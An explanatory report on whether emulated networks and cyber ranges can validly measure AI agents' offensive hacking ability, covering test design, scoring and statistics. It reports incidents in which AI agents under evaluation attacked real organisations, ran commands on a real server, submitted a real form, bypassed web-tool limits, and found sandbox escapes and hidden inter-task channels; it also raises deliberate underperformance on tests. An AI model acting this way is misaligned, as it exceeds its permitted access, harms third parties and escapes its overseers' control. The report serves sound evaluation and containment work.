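# Can Emulated Internet Environments Validly Measure the Offensive Cyber Capability of AI Agents?

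## What these tests are and why they moved offline

An offensive agent is an AI model with tools and a control program that tries to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Since at least 2024, AI companies and government institutes have tested such agents to learn how much harm a model could do when used by an attacker or acting on its own. The tests take place largely in artificial environments: hacking puzzles, imitation company networks, stored copies of web pages, and imitation online services. Some tests also gave the agent access to the live internet, and in 2026 several agents used that access to act against real organisations. That October, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, restricted internet access in its tests, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI cut it off for much of their testing and training. Governments' and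 companies' beliefs about AI hacking now depend more on how well the artificial environments represent real networks and services.

### An agent at work

The model in an AI agent only produces text. A control program, often called a scaffold, sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, runs any command in its reply and sends back the output. The model reads the output and writes its next command. This loop continues until the agent submits an answer or uses up its budget.

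In a beginner's puzzle, the agent might have to find a secret string somewhere in a folder. It first asks for a list of files, and the control program returns a single name, "postcard.txt". The agent opens the file and finds one line of jumbled letters. The line looks like a common encoding that email programs use for attachments, so the agent runs a standard decoder and gets "flag{paper-boat}". It submits this string, and a script compares it with the stored answer. A hard task works the same way but takes many more steps, and the agent has to notice and undo its mistakes along the way.

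These commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the model's access to outside systems (AISI, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*). The tools inside vary. AISI (2024) gave its agents a Python interpreter, a command line and the ability to edit files. For harder puzzles, it added the specialist software that human players use.

### Puzzles, networks and stand-ins for the internet

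The postcard puzzle is a very small capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained hacking puzzle that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string called the flag. The flag never changes, so marking is automatic. CTF tasks began as contests for people. In AISI's 2024 round, the most capable models solved more than half of a set aimed at high school students.

A cyber range is much larger. It is an isolated network of real or virtual machines built to resemble an organisation's systems. An agent may have to get into one machine, work out what else is on the network and repeat this several times before it reaches its goal. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute moved from adapted public CTF tasks to its own ranges because the tasks lacked realism, had limited complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI's ranges combine various operating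 systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. In spring 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack exercises from start to finish.

Testers also need substitutes for the parts of the internet beyond the target. A web snapshot is a stored set of web pages and server responses that the test system replays in place of the live web. A simulated service replaces an online service such as mail, code hosting or name lookup (which turns a web address into a machine's numeric address).

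A designer can build a substitute by emulation or simulation, and the choice affects what a score can show. Emulation runs real software on substitute infrastructure, so the software responds as it would elsewhere. Simulation replaces the system with a model that only imitates its responses. If a test needs a mail server, a designer can emulate one by installing the same mail program that companies use, along with any bugs the test team does not know about. To simulate one, the designer writes a script, or prompts a language model, to send plausible replies. An agent cannot discover an unknown bug in the mail program in a simulation, because the program is not there, and an apparent breakthrough may come from a mistake in the imitation. The field uses both terms loosely. AISI uses "cyber-attack simulations" for exercises on ranges that run real software, and a service described as simulated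 may have real server software behind it.

### What a score can mean

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 CTF tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. It would be weaker if the agent had memorised published solutions, since the score would then reflect recall as well as hacking skill. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other targets and conditions, such as a network monitored by staff. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts later results outside the test. If agents that score 60 later break into no more real systems than agents that score 30, the test has little predictive validity, even if it looks realistic.

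*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success proves the agent can do at least that much. The paper also accepts that a score can support statistical predictions about further tasks from the same set. If the testers drew their 100 tasks at random from a large pool, then allowing for sampling error, the agent's success rate on the whole pool is probably between about 50 and 70%. But a real company's network is not in that pool, and it is unclear how far a capability carries over from one context to another.

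Failures are harder to interpret because they may reflect poor elicitation. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out an agent's full ability. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing changed agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the frontier of AI appeared to move. A score therefore describes a model with a particular set of tools and a particular budget. Internet access is one of those tools, so a tester who removes it changes the elicitation as well as the security.

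Capability, what an agent can do when it tries, also differs from propensity, what it tends to do. A model that refuses nearly every request to hack may still be good at hacking once somebody gets past the refusals. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety eval" for tests of propensity, which check whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Evaluators measuring offensive capability instead try to eliminate refusals. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes its set-up as "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

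### Who relies on the scores

Anthropic uses safety evaluations to help decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. Capability scores inform these decisions through safety frameworks, documents in which a company says what precautions it will take if its models reach certain levels of danger. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, describes evaluations as a large component of the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the paper, evaluators first assess how a system could cause harm, then design proxy tasks to estimate its ability to do so. The validity of an evaluation depends on how well performance on those tasks reflects the real threat. Companies also want to know about models they have not built yet, which they can only assess by extrapolating from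 existing ones.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, as well as for manipulation, loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. A result near a threshold can interrupt training. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI's internal evaluations indicated that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the "critical" cybersecurity threshold of the company's Preparedness Framework. That finding, together with a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models bound for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold.

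Governments also use the results. The UK government draws on AISI's findings for policy decisions and in its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. None of these readers can ordinarily rerun the test, so they depend on the testers to state its limits. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading an AI evaluation as scientists read a paper in a journal club, by asking what the experiment measured and what claims that supports. Developers may release a dangerous model with thin safeguards if its score is too low, or hold back a model that defenders could have used if its score is too high.

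### October 2026

AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because this mirrored "the tools an attacker would have" (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after discovering in late July that some agents had used the access against real people and organisations. On 1 October it announced that it could resume most testing, having tightened controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations as they ran, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported this work, which was not yet finished.

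Anthropic reached its own decision through a long search of its records. In July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the models reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They revealed one more incident, which brought the total to four. It dated from January 2026, and the model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

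Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others like them. This is some reassurance, although Claude belongs to the model family under investigation. Testers had believed certain environments were closed when they were open, so an older score labeled "offline" may have come from a test with internet access.

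Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported further cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

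Anthropic nonetheless cut internet access for all its internal evaluations, having already done so for some of its riskiest cyber evaluations, according to the company's statement in Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). The cut is to last until Anthropic has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures can stop such behaviour. The company added that in many of the cases Claude had been working on ambiguous or impossible tasks. Offline testing can create the same problem, because a task that depends on a page or service missing from the substitute is also impossible to complete. An agent may then do strange things that reflect the gap in the environment more than how it would behave elsewhere.

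OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* followed on 23 October and described offline environments for both training and evaluating frontier models, with stored web content replacing live access during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, presented the change as a response to a series of incidents. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new boundaries, and they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. Disconnecting an environment does not guarantee that agents this strong will stay offline, so testers have to keep checking.

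Australian government guidance now covers containment of this sort. *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, is for organisations that test agents able to run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or that run models with reduced safeguards. It advises them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, limit permissions, use short-lived credentials that operators can revoke, and test emergency shutdown procedures. It also cautions against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. This is especially important in capability tests, where testers have often switched those safeguards off and only the environment contains the agent.

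But attackers still have the internet, where they read documentation, download published tools, rent servers and look up the people who work at a target. An agent tested without these resources may score lower than the same model would in an attacker's hands, and a model with a low score is more likely to be cleared for release. Yet testers can no longer safely give the agent a live connection, especially after removing its safeguards to measure its full ability. An emulated internet solves this problem only to the extent that the agent performs there as it would on the real one.

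## What it takes to infer real-world success from a test score

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 below the strongest American models. It reported that K3 completed an attack on an imitation company network in one of ten attempts and never succeeded at the hardest stage of another test. A reader might conclude from results like these that one model beats another, that an agent can do something at least once, that it would succeed at a certain rate on real targets, or that it cannot do something. Evidence for one of these conclusions may not support the others.

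### Four claims and the evidence they need

Ranking agents requires the least realism of any inference from a test score. If two agents attack the same targets with the same tools and budget, many flaws in the environment affect both and partly cancel out. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on an imitation company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest downloadable model at hacking, and step 28.5 for the best American models.

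Counts of complete attacks are noisier. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That gap could be due to chance, since two copies of the same agent, each with a true success rate of 50%, would differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. Comparing agents task by task helps, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired differences with their standard errors.

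A ranking of models can also depend on the tools they are given. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested each model with an attacking machine but no menu of tools or supporting software, and only Claude Mythos completed the intrusion. Adding an inexpensive control program then erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen warned that testing models in isolation understates the risk. Attackers will generally use whatever software helps, so a ranking of models tested without it may not hold in real attacks.

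One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can do something. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from K3's single solve that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. Testers still have to check that the success was genuine, since *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found numerous ways in which agents' scores can fail to reflect their underlying ability. The limit to small, weakly defended systems also matters, because The Last Ones has no active defenders (people or programs that respond to the attacker), so a solve there is weak evidence that an agent could succeed against companies that have them.

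An agent with a low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try repeatedly. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

It is much harder to estimate how often an agent would succeed on real targets. Six solves in ten attempts is a success rate for one network that the testers built. To infer a rate for hospitals from it, they would need either a representative sample of hospitals or a good account of how hospitals differ from the test network.

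Claims that a model cannot do something are even harder to support. ExploitBench is a public test of 41 tasks built on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any command on the target, while the strongest models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. Even if the flaws in the test were a random sample of all such flaws, a model able to exploit one in twenty would fail on all 41 about 12% of the time.

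A claim that an agent lacks a capability must also hold for better prompts, better tools and larger budgets than the testers tried. AISI found that raising the budget on its ranges from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. An agent that scored zero at the lower budget could therefore have just run out of tokens.

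*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a full argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm would require. The developer starts with the easiest routes to such harm, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. It then chooses proxy tasks and shows that a model that fails them would also fail at the real attack. It sets the pass marks by measuring how people of different skill levels perform on the same tasks. Finally, it shows that the testers brought out the model's full ability and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

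Any step in this inference can fail. A developer under commercial pressure may pick tasks that its model happens to do badly. A state may train the model on its private collection of vulnerabilities, which the testers could not do. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to leave room for gains from such training.

A model's failure on a test can soon be out of date. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The April result may have been right for the version tested, but it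 did not show a lasting limit on Mythos Preview. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more generally that performance depends heavily on the prompt and the test examples, so it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

What a test result implies about real attacks depends on whether the test's flaws make it easier or harder than the real thing. If a range is easier than a real network, failure is stronger evidence and success is weaker evidence, because an agent that cannot break into an undefended network will probably not manage a defended one. Taking away a resource that attackers have makes the test harder, which has the opposite effect. An offline range without defenders has both flaws, and it is hard to say which is larger, so neither its successes nor its failures are a reliable guide to real attacks.

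### What benchmark designers usually check

Designers of AI tests often provide little evidence on any of this. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Easily obtained datasets were the only source of test items for 12.3% of the papers and a partial source for another 27.0%. The review excludes tests that companies release without formal peer review and is not specific to hacking, so cyber ranges could do better or worse than these figures.

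One of the paper's eight recommendations is to measure only the intended ability. Cooling Tower shows why this matters. If an agent gets stuck before it reaches the industrial equipment, its score mostly measures how well it handled the IT part, not whether it can attack that equipment. A designer could test the IT part separately and start some runs after it.

But a well-built test may still be a poor predictor. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, points out that cleaning up a dataset does not automatically improve its predictive validity. Similarly, giving a cyber range more realistic software and better scoring might not make it better at predicting break-ins. Finding out requires comparing its scores with real break-ins.

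### Reweighting a score for real targets

Suppose testers have reliable success rates for several types of target, but the test contains these types in different proportions from the real world. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when a correction is possible. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles, measure a treatment's effect in every age group, and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, they can weight the Los Angeles results by New York's age distribution instead of running a second trial.

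For an offensive agent, the formula becomes:

real success rate = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(success | z) × P<sub>real</sub>(z)

Here z is a type of target, P(success | z) is the agent's success rate on that type in the test, and P<sub>real</sub>(z) is that type's share of real targets. The sum runs over all types. The table works through an example with hypothetical figures for four types, which differ in whether the owner has installed the latest security fixes ("patched") and whether anyone is monitoring the network ("watched").

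| Type of target | Success rate in test | Share of test | Share of real targets | Contribution to real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched, unwatched | 90% | 70% | 10% | 9 points |
| Unpatched, watched | 50% | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Patched, unwatched | 30% | 15% | 30% | 9 points |
| Patched, watched | 5% | 5% | 40% | 2 points |
| All targets | | 100% | 100% | 30 points |

The agent scores 73% in the test because most of the test targets are easy. With the same skill, it succeeds 30% of the time on the real mix. Reweighting can even reverse the ranking of two agents. A second agent could be worse on the easiest targets and better on the rest, with success rates of 75%, 55%, 40% and 15%. It would score lower than the first agent in the test, at 65%, but higher on the real mix, at about 37%.

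The formula works only if the test includes every relevant type of target. Without any patched, watched targets, the testers would have no data on 40% of real-world targets. The other types contribute 28 points, so the real-world success rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. More runs on those other types would not narrow that range.

The success rate within each type must also be the same in the test as in the real world. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of characteristics "S-admissible" if, once we know them, the difference between the two settings has no further effect on the outcome. "Watched" is probably too crude to qualify, because it could describe both a range where software records alerts nobody reads and a company where staff disconnect a machine within minutes. If real defenders cut the agent's success on unpatched, watched targets from 50% to 20%, the overall rate drops from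 30% to 24%.

A label can also mislead when it only stands in for the factor that matters. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a version of their trial in which the researchers record people's language skills instead of their age. Language skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age. If that correlation differs between cities, weighting by language skill can produce a wrong answer. Patching could be a similar stand-in. A company that installs updates promptly may also have strong passwords and keep its important systems separate, and these defenses may be what stops the attacker. A range designer can patch every machine but leave the passwords weak, so a patched range may lack defenses that a patched company has.

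An agent may also change the type of its target. For example, a clumsy agent that sets off an alarm turns an unwatched network into a watched one. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the simple formula fails if the treatment (here, the attack) affects z (the target's type), and that each type must then be weighted by its share after the treatment. Testers could avoid the problem by classifying targets by a trait they had before the attack, such as whether the company has a security team. Otherwise they would have to estimate how often real defenders notice the agent being tested.

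The real-world success rate also depends on which targets are counted. The shares in the table might describe all companies, but criminals can look for easy victims. If an attacker only went after unpatched, unwatched networks, the agent would succeed 90% of the time, compared with 73% on the test. So the same test score can overstate the danger to a typical company and understate how often a selective attacker would succeed.

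Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A tester who says only that a range "may not reflect real networks" has declared a threat to validity. If the tester also published the target types, the success rate for each and the assumed share of each, readers could see the assumptions and substitute their own shares. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise argues that any inference from a benchmark score needs stated conditions that justify it.

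### Small differences over a long attack

Most real intrusions involve many steps, so small differences between a range and a real network can compound. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps on the range completes 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%, of its attacks. If its success rate per step drops to 85% on real networks, it completes 0.85<sup>10</sup>, or about 20%. A tester who compared only individual steps would find a ten-point gap and might consider the range a good match, even though the agent completes only about a third as many attacks on real networks.

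Retries greatly reduce this effect. If the agent can repeat each failed step once, with the same chance as before, its success rates per step rise to 99.75% and 97.75%. It then completes about 98% of attacks in the easier setting and 80% in the harder one. If it instead restarts the whole attack, with a 20% chance of success each time, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

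But a retry helps only if the failure was bad luck. It won't help if the owner has fixed the flaw, and on a monitored network the failure may reveal the agent. Suppose defenders remove the agent half the time when its first attempt at a step fails. With 85% success per attempt and one retry per step, it completes about 41% of attacks instead of 80%. The Last Ones has no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so retries there are less risky than on a monitored network.

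The steps of real attacks are not independent, either. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. Its manual review of failed runs found a similar pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). In *h1* (2025), a model trained only on single school maths problems solved 87% of those but 7% of chains of four. If the steps in a chain were independent, it would have solved 57% of the chains. Neither paper is about hacking, but a hacking agent also has to work from its own earlier notes and guesses.

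Differences among targets can have the opposite effect. If half of all networks are so weak that every step succeeds, and the agent succeeds at 70% of steps on the other half, its average is still 85%. Yet it completes 51% of attacks rather than 20%, because every attack on the weak networks succeeds. Testers therefore cannot calculate the success rate of whole attacks from the average for single steps. They have to run whole attacks, and can use the intermediate steps to see where the range and the real network differ.

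### What ten runs can show

Whole attacks are expensive to run, so testers run few of them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used data from five runs per model on The Last Ones, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per run.

An agent that succeeds in ten runs out of ten could still have a true success rate well below 100%. An agent with a rate of 69% would get ten successes in a row about 2.5% of the time, since 0.69<sup>10</sup> is about 0.025. The usual 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower bound here is about 69%. Five successes in five runs would give a lower bound of only 48%. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported 12 successes in 12 runs on AISI's Zero Energy range, which gives a lower bound of about 74%. Mixed results from ten runs give wider intervals,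 from 7% to 65% for three successes and from 26% to 88% for six.

All these intervals are for one range. They estimate how well the agent would do if it attacked the same network again with the same tools and budget. Another hundred runs would narrow the intervals but provide no information about any other network.

To learn about networks in general, testers need to run agents on many of them and account for the similarity between runs on the same network. If an agent runs ten times on each of 43 networks, and half of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between networks, the 430 runs give about as much information as 78 independent ones. Treating repeated samples as independent makes the estimated error too small, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a correction. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition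 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### Comparing emulated and live targets directly

The best way to check an emulated environment would be to run the same agent against the real network it copies. A research team would find a varied group of organisations willing to authorise an attack within agreed limits, then build an emulated copy of each organisation's network with the same software versions, settings and defences. The agent would attack both the real network and the copy, in random order, with the same tools and budget and no memory of the other attempt. If the team also wants to measure how defenders ordinarily respond, most of the defenders should not know when the attack is coming.

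This design produces a pair of results for each organisation, one emulated and one live. An organisation with an unusually strong network should be hard to attack in both versions, so comparing the two results removes much of the variation between organisations.

Roboticists have used paired trials to correct simulator results. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and repeated the trials in simulation. Their method uses a few pairs to estimate the simulator's average error, then corrects the results of many more simulated trials. The same method might be applied to a hacking agent. If the agent succeeded in 70% of the emulated attacks and 45% of the live ones across 60 matched pairs, the difference would be 25 points. If it then succeeded in 74%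 of 600 further emulated attacks, its estimated success rate on live targets would be 74 minus 25, or 49%.

The benefit depended on how closely the simulated results followed the real ones from trial to trial. At a correlation of 0.72, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. At 0.59 the reduction was over 20%, and at a correlation near zero there was none. These reductions are modest for a simulator that the team had carefully matched to its own laboratory. An emulated network might do better, since it can run the same software as the original, but testers would need live trials to find out.

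An ordinary significance test is a poor way to decide whether an emulated range is close enough to live targets to replace them altogether, because it looks for evidence of a difference, and a small study often finds none even when one exists. If an agent succeeds five times out of ten in both settings, the measured gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −44 to +44 percentage points. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the gap is small. The team decides beforehand on the largest gap it would accept, and calls the two settings equivalent only if the data rule out a larger gap in either direction.

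With separate groups of emulated and live runs, the approximate number of runs in each group, or arm, is:

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 1.282)<sup>2</sup> / d<sup>2</sup>

Here p is the success rate and d is the largest acceptable gap. The value 1.645 allows a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence, and 1.282 gives an 80% chance of passing (the test's "power") if there is truly no gap. For a success rate of 50% and a margin of 10 points, n is about 430 runs per arm. If the true gap were 5 points, which is still acceptable, the team would need about 1,240 runs per arm to have the same chance of passing. If the runs were paired and the emulated and live results had a correlation of 0.6, about 170 pairs would replace the 430 runs per arm. These figures assume that each run or pair involves a different target, or that results on the same target are unrelated.

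Tests so far have been smaller. In the exercise where AISI discovered its agents' attacks on real systems, it compared two ranges using seven models and 122 runs, or about nine runs per model on each range.

The right margin depends on the claim. A gap between 50% and 60% would hardly change anyone's view of a model's danger. But with the same 10-point margin, a range where an agent never succeeds could pass as equivalent to live targets that the agent breaks into 8% of the time, and a developer might then report that the model cannot break into such targets. A claim of inability would need a far smaller margin. With a success rate of 1% in both settings and a margin of one point, the formula gives roughly 1,700 runs on the range and another 1,700 against live systems.

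## Cyber ranges: how an emulated company network is built and scored

A paired trial against real organisations would need a faithful copy of each network, but most cyber ranges represent invented companies. Their designers install software that real companies use and arrange weaknesses so that at least one route leads from the agent's starting point to its goal. AISI has not released its ranges, but *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set in enough detail to follow the construction step by step. One part of the set contains 15 real web applications with 110 known vulnerabilities, and the other contains eight imitation company networks.

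### Building the network

A designer first chooses whether to run the network's computers as virtual machines or containers. A virtual machine is a complete computer in software with its own operating system, so one server can host Windows desktops alongside Linux servers. A container is lighter because it packages a program with its files and settings but shares the core of the host's operating system. Liu and colleagues used containers on a single server, which makes their networks easy to copy and restart. But Linux containers cannot run Windows, and Liu and colleagues say they did not test attacks on Windows domains, the central directories of users and permissions that many companies use to manage staff accounts.

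The eight networks contain 156 machines in total, about 20 each, and each network is divided into three to seven subnets (sections with limited access to one another). At first the agent can reach only the public-facing subnet. A few machines belong to two subnets, and the agent has to take over one of these to get further in. Only 43 of the 156 machines are on an intended attack route. The rest are decoys or supporting services, so an agent that treats every machine as equally promising wastes most of its effort.

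Accounts, permissions and data link the machines. In one network, the agent has to break into a company wiki, recover login details there, use them to open the company's code repository, and read another application's source code to find a flaw. The designers had to create the accounts, plant the login details in the wiki and fill the repository with code. No agent completed this chain without hints. Agents got into the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they never found the login details for the repository.

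Where the agent starts determines how much of an attack the test covers. In AgentCyberRange, the agent starts outside the network with only the addresses of the public-facing machines. In AISI's ranges, the agent already has access to the network, so they don't test phishing, stolen passwords or any other way of getting in.

The agent works from an attacking machine. Liu and colleagues equipped theirs with short instructions and the standard programs that professional testers use to scan networks, guess passwords and relay traffic. The agent could also install more software, so the machine could reach outside software libraries or copies of them.

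The objective is to take over as many machines as possible within 500 steps and two hours. The prompt also includes advice that some entry points may be decoys and that many shallow break-ins usually score better than full control of one machine. An agent that follows this advice will spread across the network, while a real intruder who wants one particular database might not.

After each run, the testers have to restore the range to its original state. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target. In a comparison, such leftovers would inflate the score of whichever agent went second. AgentCyberRange gives each attempt its own copy of the network and cleans up afterwards. Commercial suppliers also run many copies at once. One of them, SpecterOps, designed and built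 the ranges for AISI's research paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, according to a note of thanks from AISI in the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

A range of this kind runs real web applications, databases and network protocols, but the company is fictional. It has no employees, and its accounts and documents were created for the test. The vulnerabilities can be real or added deliberately. Of the 110 in AgentCyberRange's web applications, 74 are real flaws, including 18 that were undisclosed when the team collected them. The team created the other 36, in one case by removing a safety check from the blogging software WordPress.

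### Scoring an attack

Designers can score a range by flags, milestones or complete attacks. With flags, the agent has to read a hidden string from a machine, as in CTF tasks. For its networks, AgentCyberRange instead has the agent write a small marker file on each machine it takes over, and a checking program looks for these files. If a task requires full control of the machine, the file has to go in a folder that only an administrator can change. Milestone scoring gives credit for each intermediate step, while end-to-end scoring counts only the runs that reach the final goal.

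The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each make five attempts at a ten-step attack:

| | Steps completed in each attempt | Average steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10, 2, 10, 1, 2 | 5.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Agent B | 7, 8, 7, 6, 7 | 7.0 | 0 of 5 |

Agent B scores higher on milestones, but Agent A completes more attacks. Agent A has every skill the attack requires, though it often goes wrong early. Agent B is steadier but may lack the one skill needed for step 9. Agent A is therefore more dangerous today if the attacker can retry. Agent B's milestone score may still be the better warning about its successor, which might need only one more improvement to complete the attack every time.

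AgentCyberRange ranks two models differently depending on how many attempts it counts. With a single attempt at each network, Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Max took over 19.5% of the scored machines and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 took over 12.2%. When Liu and colleagues counted a machine as taken if any of three attempts succeeded, Claude led by 22.0% to 19.5%. These percentages fit a total of 41 scored machines, so Qwen led by 8 machines to 5 on one attempt and Claude by 9 to 8 over three. Both leads are too small to support a firm ranking. Claude's figures also exclude 12 trials in which it refused to continue for safety reasons, so they are a better measure of its capability than of what an ordinary user would get from it.

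Automatic checking can also miss real successes. For a web application, AgentCyberRange's checker first confirms that the attack had an effect, such as reading a random string from the database. It then compares the web address the agent attacked with the one on its list of known flaws. This stops an agent from getting credit for one flaw by exploiting another of the same type, but flaws outside the list earn nothing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got no credit for finding a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image-generation workflows, that let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. A new flaw in widely used software could be worth more to an attacker than many of the listed ones.

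### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Of its cyber ranges, AISI has published the most about The Last Ones. The range has about 20 machines in four subnets, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps, which run from scouting the network to taking it over completely. Its companion range, Cooling Tower, has industrial equipment.

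In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI gave it ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed the range in three and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never completed the range.

That six-step lead came mostly from Mythos Preview's three complete runs, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, which is not much past halfway and only slightly further than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's overall average of about two-thirds of the steps therefore does not mean that it reliably gets that far.

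Other models had fewer attempts or lower token limits. Claude Opus 4.5 had 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million, and the older GPT-4o never had more than 10 million. Even with ten attempts, the reported success rate can change. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first account of the model, while AISI's figure in May was 3 of 10.

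The newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May finished twice as often as the earlier one and solved Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that a later version of the same model can change estimates of what AI can do without any new release. If a safety decision was based on an early version, the model may therefore need to be tested again before it goes on sale.

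Both ranges arrange their steps in a chain, so an agent that gets stuck never attempts the later ones. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from GLM-5.2's progress alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

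The best agents can now solve harder ranges than these. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had solved the harder Zero Energy range, which has no planted route, in every completed run.

### What hints reveal

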